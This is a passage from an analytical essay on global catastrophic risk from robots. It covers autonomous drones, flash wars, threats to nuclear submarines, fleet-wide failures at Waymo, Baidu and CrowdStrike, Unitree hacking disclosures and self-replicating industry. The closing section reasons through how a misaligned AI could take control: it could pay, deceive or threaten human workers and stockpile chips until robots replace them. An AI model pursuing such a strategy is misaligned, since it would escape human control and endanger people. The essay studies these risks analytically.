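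Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is much harder to stop that way. Experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe jamming as one of the main reasons for developing autonomy. They still expect to need operators for years, partly because a drone flying a long way alone could mistakenly attack civilians or its own side. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that the pressures of battle will eventually remove humans from targeting decisions altogether.

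Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often drones have already attacked without human control. A drone that picked its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one that a pilot aimed, and armies rarely publish their settings or flight records. In a report on treaty talks, Anews notes that public information does not always show what role humans played in an attack. A UN report in 2021 suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control. Maas and colleagues point out that it has been hard to confirm whether drones capable of full autonomy have used it in Ukraine.

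There is better evidence that drones often coordinate. Kallenborn writes in *Swarming Drones* that in May 2021 Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat. The drones may not have chosen whom to kill, since a swarm can search an area together while a person makes every decision to attack.

It is hard to judge how many drones are intercepted because both armies keep adapting and neither publishes figures that outsiders can check. Ukraine's air force reports stopping most of the long-range drones that Russia launches at its cities, but there is no comparable count for small drones at the front. Soldiers protect themselves with jammers, nets and interceptor drones, and by spreading out. UA.News reports, citing Firsov, that Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few. Scharre was right that defences would appear, but they have not made small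 drones useless, and civilians in a city would have far less protection than soldiers at the front.

Published prices are equally unreliable. Reports commonly put a basic first-person-view drone at a few hundred dollars, several times Aguirre's figure. Better sensors or computers raise the price. Even so, 100 million drones at $500 each would cost $50 billion, which a large state could afford over several years.

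### Whether drones alone could kill ten million people

Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions. The threshold here is ten million, so their conclusion applies even more strongly. They argued partly that factories could not supply enough drones, but Ukraine's production has weakened that argument. At Aguirre's two drones per death, killing ten million people would take two years of the output that Zelensky claims. It would take ten years at ten drones per death and fifty years at fifty.

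Their other reasons still hold. Small drones have a short range, so an attacker would have to move millions of them close to their victims, in several parts of the world, without anyone stopping the shipments. Terrorists could kill many people with drones, but they would struggle to assemble a force of that size in secret. Most governments that want to destroy foreign cities already have faster ways to do it, and drones would give the victims time to hide, fight back or find allies.

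A government that attacked its own population would avoid several of these difficulties. It would control the roads and airspace, its victims would have no army, and it could continue for months. Maas and colleagues say that genocide and mass repression may be exceptions to their conclusion and deserve more study. Such a campaign could kill millions in one large country, and would be even easier for a ruler whose robot forces obeyed only a few people. That many deaths would make it a global catastrophe even if the killing stopped at the border. This is the most plausible way for drones to reach the threshold directly, though nobody has seriously estimated its probability.

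### Unintended escalation

Autonomous weapons could also contribute to a catastrophe by starting or widening a war that is then fought with other weapons. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drones programmed to return fire. One drone misclassifies a harmless manoeuvre as an attack and shoots. The other side's drones return fire within seconds, more join in, and both countries lose ships before a commander on either side understands what happened. The danger would come from how the two navies' rules interact, even though each rule might seem reasonable and work exactly as designed.

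In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre calls this possibility a "flash war", after the flash crashes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and they cancelled some of that day's trades. No authority can halt two armies or undo the first few minutes of a battle.

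This can happen even if machines don't make the decision to fire. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, is more concerned about software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Such software can give unpredictable advice in situations unlike its training data, and real crises are often unprecedented. A commander who expects the enemy to act within minutes may approve the advice without checking it, in which case requiring human approval would provide little protection.

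Past incidents give some reason to doubt that clashes between drones would escalate so easily. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In September 2025, NATO aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland and no wider war followed. But leaders had hours to think in both cases, which they would not have in a flash war.

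A clash between drones would end when the available drones ran out, unless governments chose to keep fighting. It would kill ten million people only if it grew into a major war, most likely a nuclear one.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and nuclear war

Maas and colleagues find that military AI has much greater potential to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms. This is largely because a nuclear war could kill far more people. American planners estimated that their 1962 war plan would kill 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Some climate scientists think that smoke from 100 nuclear explosions over cities could damage harvests enough to put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, though others dispute their models. AI would therefore create a large risk even if it only slightly raised the chance of nuclear war. If that chance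 were 1 percent a year, for example, and AI raised it to 1.1 percent, there would be one additional nuclear war every thousand years on average.

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, most of which involve software alone, such as automated launch decisions, false information and cyberattacks on command systems. Robots matter mainly because they could threaten the weapons a country relies on to strike back. Nuclear states hide missiles on submarines, and some also move them on trucks, so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. As long as both sides believe enough of these weapons would survive, neither gains by attacking first. If cheap naval drones could follow submarines for weeks, or aircraft could keep watch on every mobile launcher, that belief would weaken.

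An attacker would need near-perfect success, because a single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the enemy has only about a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). But the outcomes might not be independent, because a tracking method that works on one submarine may well work on others of the same design. This would be a common-cause failure like those in robot fleets. If all ten shared the same weakness, the chance of losing them all could approach 90 percent.

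The technology for this may be a long way off. Oceans are vast, and seawater blocks radio signals, which makes it hard for drones to report what they find. Maas and colleagues also cite researchers who doubt that developers can collect enough reliable images of mobile launchers to train software to find them. But fear of the technology could do harm much sooner. A government that believed its submarines were exposed might build more warheads, or prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An officer with less time and more nervous superiors might decide differently.

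In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from inside Russia, destroying or damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that such attacks do not automatically lead to disaster. But bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear force to find, and the attack did not touch Russia's submarines and missiles. Threatening those would be much more dangerous, and even a few hundred robots that seemed able to follow submarines could be enough to frighten a government. Limits on the number of drones would therefore do little to reduce this risk.

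## Faults and attacks that reach a whole fleet

Unarmed robots could still do great harm if a whole fleet broke down or came under an attacker's control at the same time. The beta-factor model quantifies the share of faults that affect every robot at once, but it does not cover their causes.

Most faults and attacks that reach a whole fleet come through something the robots share. Every robot in a fleet usually runs the same software and gets updates through one channel, so a single error or intruder in that channel can change every machine within hours. Robots may also hold the same digital keys, the secret numbers a machine uses to check that a command is legitimate, so a thief who gets one robot's key has the key to the rest. Many robots also depend on a phone network, or on remote staff who help when a robot can't proceed on its own, and all the robots can lose that support at the same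 time.

Robots with the same learned model also tend to respond alike to the same surroundings. In November 2026 California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on one highway. Because Waymo's cars all have, in effect, the same driver, the state could not single out one bad driver as it can when it takes away a person's licence.

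### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at junctions and stayed there with their hazard lights blinking.

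The cars' software could handle a junction where the traffic lights were out. Waymo (2026) told its state regulator in a filing that a car treats such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published in the days after the blackout, describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment.

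The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

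Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in several cities, according to the Reuters story *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

A made-up example shows how such a system can work well for years and then fail within an hour. Suppose that 800 cars share 70 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can give 140 answers a minute. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests, the fleet sends about 76 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. If the lights go out and each car drives for only two minutes between requests, the assistants fall behind until about 450 cars are waiting at any moment, and each request waits more than three minutes for an assistant.

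A queue of cars waiting for help is worse than a queue of phone calls because the cars block the road while they wait. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Assistants might have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. None of these accounts mentions a death.

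Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News says the cars lost contact with their base when the phone network failed, and experts who spoke to Axios suspected the same. In its filing, Waymo attributes the problem to the volume of requests and does not mention a lost connection. Extra staff would shorten a queue of requests but would not help a car that cannot reach them. An earthquake could easily cause both a surge in requests and a loss of connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

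Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it also creates a message that can reach many cars at once. If somebody sent it by mistake or an intruder forged it, all those cars could become less cautious.

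*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company's cars added to another San Francisco traffic jam on 4 July 2026. This suggests that fixing one shared weakness leaves others to find. It is not evidence that the blackout fix failed, since a power cut and a holiday crowd are different problems.

### Baidu's stalled taxis in Wuhan

A larger share of a fleet may have failed three months later in Wuhan, China. At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began to receive reports of driverless taxis stopping in traffic. More than 100 cars belonging to Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, had stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to the police statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing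 on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Some people were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited by Reuters in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police knew of no injuries.

The police did not explain the malfunction. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost their link to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. If this is right, the cars stopped as their designers intended. A robot's "safe state" is the condition it enters when something goes wrong, chosen to do the least harm. Stopping may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is a poor choice for a hundred cars on fast roads. Tests on one car at a time could easily miss this problem.

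It is unclear how much of the fleet stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, but the Los Angeles Times reports only "hundreds", so the share that stopped could be about a tenth or several times that. If nine cars in ten kept going, knowing what protected them would be useful, but Baidu has not published an explanation.

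The Chinese government responded by halting new licences for driverless cars nationwide and suspending Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that permits were available again by late July. Baidu's taxis returned to three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Wuhan managed without them for four months because it still had human drivers, and Baidu's rivals kept operating in other cities.

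### Flaws that could spread between Unitree robots

Accidents usually make robots stop, but an attacker might keep them moving. The best-documented examples concern Unitree, a Chinese company that sells relatively cheap humanoids and robot dogs. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a wireless flaw in two of its humanoid and two of its four-legged models. The flaw gave an attacker complete control, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers said that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without further human action. Their published demonstration only made a robot restart.

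Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

A second disclosure came in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of Unitree's G1 humanoid without touching it, then used one compromised robot to attack another. He tried this on only two robots in the same room. Unitree cooperated much better this time, fixing the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paying him $5,000. But when Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, nobody had confirmed a fix for the robot's own software (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, The Hacker News, 2026). It was also unclear whether other models had the same flaws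 (*Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, SC Media, 2026).

A test on two robots shows that one can infect another, but not that an infection would travel far. An infection keeps growing only if each infected robot infects, on average, more than one other before somebody notices. That might happen in a warehouse with dozens of G1s, but a robot alone in a laboratory has none nearby to infect. Short-range wireless spread would therefore probably die out within a building or campus unless people moved infected robots elsewhere.

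An attack through the internet has no such limit. In a 2025 talk listed in the programme of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao claim that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Software updates are another possible route. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the American government's database of security flaws, describes a weakness in the protection of Unitree's updates that appeared to affect all the company's products as of 26 February 2026. These claims are more worrying than the two-robot demonstration because they concern the entire fleet, although neither shows that anyone has used such a flaw to hurt people.

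Laflamme warned that an intruder could turn off the G1's collision detection and other safety checks. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) and could badly injure a child. Using thousands of robots to injure people in different rooms would be harder than taking control of them, because the attacker would need software that could find and reach people in each place. Making all the robots stop would be much easier.

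### How many stalled cars would stop a city

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled what would happen if an attacker made many ordinary cars stop at once in Manhattan. They first simulated a three-lane road, stopping some of the cars at random and letting the others drive around them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of the simulations, mostly because the stalled cars lined up by chance across every lane, which blocked the road however light the traffic was.

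The probability of such a blockage follows from a short calculation. Two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road, because another car can't weave between them. If the cars stop at random places on a road *L* metres long, the chance that a given pair does this is:

q = (14/L) × (2 − 14/L)

For a road with *k* lanes and *n* stalled cars in each lane, the chance of a complete blockage is then:

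P = 1 − (1 − qᵏ⁻¹)^(nᵏ)

On one kilometre of two-lane road, two stalled cars in different lanes have about a 2.8 percent chance of lining up closely enough to block the road. With six stalled cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, and the chance that at least one blocks the road is about 64 percent. A third lane with six more stalled cars would cut the chance to about 15 percent, because three cars would have to line up.

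Vivek and colleagues used the formula to mark each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked, then checked which junctions drivers could still travel between. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many places lost access to hospitals and fire stations. That is about 10 percent of the cars the streets can hold, so roughly 10 percent of cars would have to stall at rush hour, and about 30 percent in medium traffic.

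The four largest carmakers each accounted for about a tenth of the cars registered in New York State. In the model, disabling one maker's cars at rush hour had a more than 40 percent chance of breaking up the city, and disabling two makers' cars had a more than 95 percent chance. Dividing the connected cars evenly among 20 separate networks reduced the chance that an attack on one network would break up the city to less than 10 percent.

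The formula also matched a test with the recorded positions of real cars, but no city has gone through such an attack. The estimates for carmakers assume that every car of a make is connected and stalls at once, which was far from true in 2019. The map treats a blocked street as closed, although people can push cars aside or drive on the pavement. On the other hand, it leaves out the ordinary jams that build up behind obstacles.

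It also leaves out junctions, because very few cars would stop in one by chance. That simplification may not hold for robotaxis. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions because they had trouble handling them, and a car stuck at a junction can block two streets. A fleet could therefore do more damage than the same number of cars stopping at random.

### One faulty update, 8.5 million computers

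The clearest example of a fleet-wide software fault is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers' computers on 19 July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines, but more than the number of industrial robots now in use.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, less than a thousandth of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe.

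A robot maker could reduce this danger by sending each update to a few machines first. If a bad update still reached the whole fleet, the robots might take longer to repair than office computers, because a technician may have to find a heavy machine on a motorway or in a field. A stalled robot matters little, though, if somebody nearby can do its job.

### What would turn a breakdown into a catastrophe

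None of these events came close to a global catastrophe, and even a much worse attack on today's robots would fall far short. Unitree has shipped more than 37,000 robots, according to the investment firm Activant Capital, which is too few to kill ten million people directly. A fleet-wide failure is more likely to kill that many if people come to depend on robots for something essential and have no other way to get it.

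People are likely to become dependent on robots for transport before they do for other essential services. Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for "mass dependence" on automated vehicles, and a US government advisory committee recommended in 2024 that planners consider how a loss of skills or labour could affect evacuations. If few people in a city could drive and its robotaxis stopped, the city might be unable to evacuate before a hurricane. That could kill thousands of people, but a failure in a single city is unlikely to kill ten million.

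Hospitals would have less time to respond, because a patient can die within minutes if a machine stops. But they have trained staff on site, and robots do not yet provide most care. The danger would grow if hospitals kept only enough nurses to supervise the robots, and those nurses had never provided the care themselves.

A long power failure is more dangerous because it also stops water pumps, refrigerators and phone networks. Robots now play little part in supplying electricity. But if electricity companies came to rely on them to repair lines, the robots could be unable to restore the grid because they would need its power to charge. A small version of this problem occurred during the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo began returning cars to its depots at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power.

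A robot failure would most plausibly kill ten million people by disrupting the food supply. The United Nations estimated that about 670 million people were hungry in 2024, and ten million is about 1.5 percent of them. A failure could kill that many by reducing harvests in several large exporting countries and pushing prices beyond what the poorest people elsewhere can pay. A failure at harvest time would do more damage, because ripe crops can spoil within weeks.

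Some farm machines can already be disabled remotely. In 2022 CNN reported that someone had remotely disabled John Deere harvesters and tractors that Russian troops had taken from a Ukrainian dealer to Chechnya. An intruder with the same access to a whole fleet could stop farmers from using their machines.

Even so, a failure could kill on this scale only if it affected several countries, lasted through the harvest and exhausted food stocks. A maker that reversed a bad update within a week would probably prevent most of the harm. An attack that left the robots' software impossible to repair remotely would be much more serious, especially during a war, when the maker might be unable or unwilling to help. For now, farms have human drivers and older machines that could take over much of the work.

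## Robots that build robots, and who would command them

Every robot now in use depends on people to mine its metals, make its parts and repair it. This dependence limits how many robots there can be and gives people a way to stop them. Robots that could do all this work themselves would remove both the limit and this way of stopping them, and it would matter far more who commanded them.

### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

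The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a common argument that no machine could. According to this argument, a machine would need a full description of itself to make a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

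Von Neumann avoided the problem by using the description in two ways. He imagined a machine with a memory tape, surrounded by spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on the tape, and throws it back if it doesn't match. It joins the right parts until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and switches that machine on. The tape never has to describe itself because the machine duplicates it. Living cells do much the same with DNA.

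Von Neumann later gave a rigorous proof for a simplified world, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but not that anyone can build a self-replicating machine. His earlier thought experiment doesn't show that either, because it imagines a sea of finished parts for the machine to use.

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA designed a factory for the Moon that would make and assemble parts for its own expansion. It would start as a 100-ton "seed" about 120 metres across. Some robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and others would dig up soil for the factory to refine into metals and shape into parts. The team estimated that a complete description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A phone can now store that much data, but nobody has written the description.

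Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how fast the factory might grow if the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year. With a year for setting up and one doubling each year after that, output would reach about 51,000 tons a year after ten years. If all the machines worked together on each new unit instead, output would reach about a million tons after ten years and over four billion after eighteen, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. All of these figures depend on the one-year copying time, which the designers chose as a trial value.

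### How much of itself a factory can make

Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-replicating system can supply. A factory with complete closure can make every part it contains, while one with partial closure needs someone to bring in what Freitas and Zachary call "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The NASA team estimated closure for raw materials by calculating how much soil the factory would have to process to get enough of each element:

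Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Rₙ is the kilograms of soil needed to supply element *n* for each kilogram of machine, Oₙ is the element's share of the machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of the element that the factory recovers, which the team assumed was 93 percent. Soil on the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 percent iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If a machine were half iron and 1 percent copper, each kilogram of it would need the iron from about 4 kilograms of soil and the copper from about 750 kilograms. If everything else in the machine were as easy to get as the iron, importing the copper would lower closure by one percentage point and cut the digging by more than 99 percent.

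The team's own results followed this pattern. A factory could get over 90 percent of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Getting all of them took 45 kilograms if the factory was designed to use only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms if it used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 percent and import the rest.

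Those percentages measure the weight of materials, which is a poor guide to how hard parts are to make. A factory could make 99 percent of itself by weight and still be unable to make a microchip.

A factory can make all of its own parts only if the list of machines it needs eventually ends. A factory that cannot make its own bearings needs a bearing machine, which has its own parts. If each kind of part requires 0.8 new kinds on average, a list of 1,000 grows to 5,000 and stops (1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If each requires one or more on average, the list never stops growing. Freitas and Zachary point out that the world economy makes all of its own machines, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, and nobody seems to have found out since.

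Using robots to make robots is not enough for closure. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory where robots would build other robots, with only 100 people supervising them. But a factory like this buys steel, motors and chips from suppliers who employ many more people. Robots have helped to make robots for more than forty years without runaway growth.

### The fear of "grey goo"

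The best-known fear about self-replication was "grey goo", the idea that microscopic machines could eat the living world as they multiplied. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself from surrounding chemicals in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of chemicals first. Bill Joy's *Wired* essay brought the idea of grey goo to a wide audience in 2000.

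Robert Freitas, who had worked on the lunar factory, examined the physical limits the same year in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machines would release a lot of heat. He estimated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, near the point at which he thought climate scientists would notice at once. Faster replicators would run hotter, so people would find them sooner. The calculation shows that grey goo could not destroy the world in two days without warning, although it does not show that grey goo is impossible.

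Drexler himself played down the danger in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they argued that natural chemicals are too varied for replicators to feed on everything. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that non-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing. Engineers would therefore have no commercial reason to build a replicator that could live in the wild, and one would be very unlikely to appear by accident. Phoenix and Drexler still thought that people might deliberately misuse the technology, according to *Grey Goo in Perspective*.

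The same reasoning applies to large robots. A robot that could mine ore, refine it, make chips and assemble a copy of itself would be extremely complicated. A more sensible approach is to have many specialised machines that together can build more of every kind, as machines in today's economy already do with human help. Researchers now take this version of self-replication most seriously.

### The industrial explosion

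In 2025 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued that advanced AI could lead to an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines at an increasing rate. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases.

In the first phase, AI systems direct human workers. A person with a headset might repair a turbine after a day's training because the software explains each step. The gain depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones, which varies widely between jobs. In the second phase, robots replace the workers, and automated factories produce both robots and more factories. In the third, machines build things atom by atom, using the technology Drexler described. This is by far the most speculative part of the argument.

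Forethought's researchers expect the second phase to begin with a doubling time of around a year and then speed up, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week. Fast replication is physically possible, since some bacteria divide every twenty minutes and fruit flies multiply many times over within a month. But flies find their food ready-made, whereas an industrial economy would have to smelt iron and etch silicon to copy itself. Biological growth rates are therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could do so.

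*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a better-grounded estimate for the second phase. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI could do all the work people now do, added the robots and chips this would need, and calculated how fast the whole system could grow by reinvesting its output. At most, it could double about once a year. With construction delays it still doubled in well under two years, and if people consumed half of the output it took 20 months.

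Growth would be so much faster than today's because workers would no longer be in short supply. Today, an extra factory is of little use if nobody is available to staff it. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out of workers.

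Binder's arithmetic is careful, but it rests on the very large assumption that AI systems can do all human work, which he accepts current systems are not close to doing. His tables date from 2017 and show how industries operate at their present size. They cannot show whether every industry could expand together without running short of suitable land, or whether courts and voters would allow it. He reports similar results for other advanced economies, and he thinks the estimate is too low because factories designed for robots would be more efficient. He may be right about that, but no such factory exists to test the claim.

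### From 100,000 robots to a billion

How quickly robots could multiply depends on their doubling time. Growing from 100,000 robots, somewhat more than all the humanoids shipped so far, to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. That would take a little over 13 years at one doubling a year, 3.3 years at one every three months, and about three months at one a week.

Doublings might also speed up as manufacturers learn. If the first took a year and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, the whole process would take about 7.5 years. Shortages could instead slow them down.

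Raw materials are not a serious obstacle to building a billion robots. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 60 million tonnes, equal to about 3 percent of the steel the world makes in a year. If each used an average of 500 watts, they would need about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates, and ten billion would need more than all of it. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double even during an industrial explosion, so the supply of electricity would slow growth in the number of robots soon after the first billion, if not before.

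Chips are harder to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. The NASA team listed microelectronics among its vitamin parts in 1980, and chips would probably still be the last thing an automated economy became able to make without people.

More ordinary parts would limit production first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful but precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears that turns the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Planetary reducers are one of the main types. The world makes about 3 million of them a year and a humanoid needs about six, so production could not exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year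 even if nobody else used them.

Better hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. Binder doubts that robots need such good hands, since people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld. But those people have human brains and a lifetime of practice with objects, which robots lack.

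A new factory also takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They left out robots that build robots, which would matter mostly after the first few waves of production.

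Actual production is much smaller. If makers ship as many humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025. Most of these machines cannot yet do useful factory work, so they add almost nothing to the next year's output.

Fast growth from a small base is also weak evidence of an industrial explosion. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War because it took workers, steel and car factories from the rest of the economy. Robot production could grow in the same way for several years. After that, mines, power stations and chip plants would have to double as well, which no economy has ever done in a year. A billion robots in three years would require something close to the third phase of the industrial explosion. A billion in 13 years is conceivable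 if AI soon learns to do most physical work, but otherwise unlikely.

### Whether an AI takeover would need robots

A large robot population would become a global danger if whoever commanded it wanted to do harm and nobody could stop the robots. The commander could be an AI system. Size alone does not make the population dangerous, since a billion robots might only repair roads.

Suppose that an AI system acquired aims its makers did not intend and tried to take control from humanity. It would run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People operate the power stations, deliver the fuel and replace the chips. If the system killed everyone, or if everyone stopped working for it, it would fail soon afterwards. To survive without people, it would need robots that could do all of this work and also repair and replace themselves. On this argument, an AI system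 that aimed to keep running would avoid destroying humanity until an automated economy existed.

An AI system could gain power over people while still relying on them for manual work, as rulers always have. It could pay them with money it had earned or stolen, persuade them that it was on their side, or threaten them. Many of them might not know what they were working for, since a contractor who installs a generator for an unfamiliar company rarely asks who owns it. The system could then build up its robots later with their help.

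This reply is convincing about an AI system taking control but less so about it killing everyone. As long as the system depends on millions of workers, it has to keep them alive, fed and at least partly willing. They can strike, sabotage machines or discover what is happening. The scarcity of capable robots is therefore a check on the worst outcomes, but it has three weaknesses.

A future shortage of spare parts would deter only a system that wants to continue existing. It would not deter a system that pursued a destructive aim without regard for its own survival, or one that obeyed a person who did the same.

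Partial closure might also be enough for a long time if an AI system had a stockpile of vitamin parts, such as chips. Suppose it had 100,000 chips and needed only 10,000 to keep running. If 5 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, it would have about 45 years to achieve full closure before it ran short. It would still need robots to maintain its power supply, but they would not have to run a chip factory at first.

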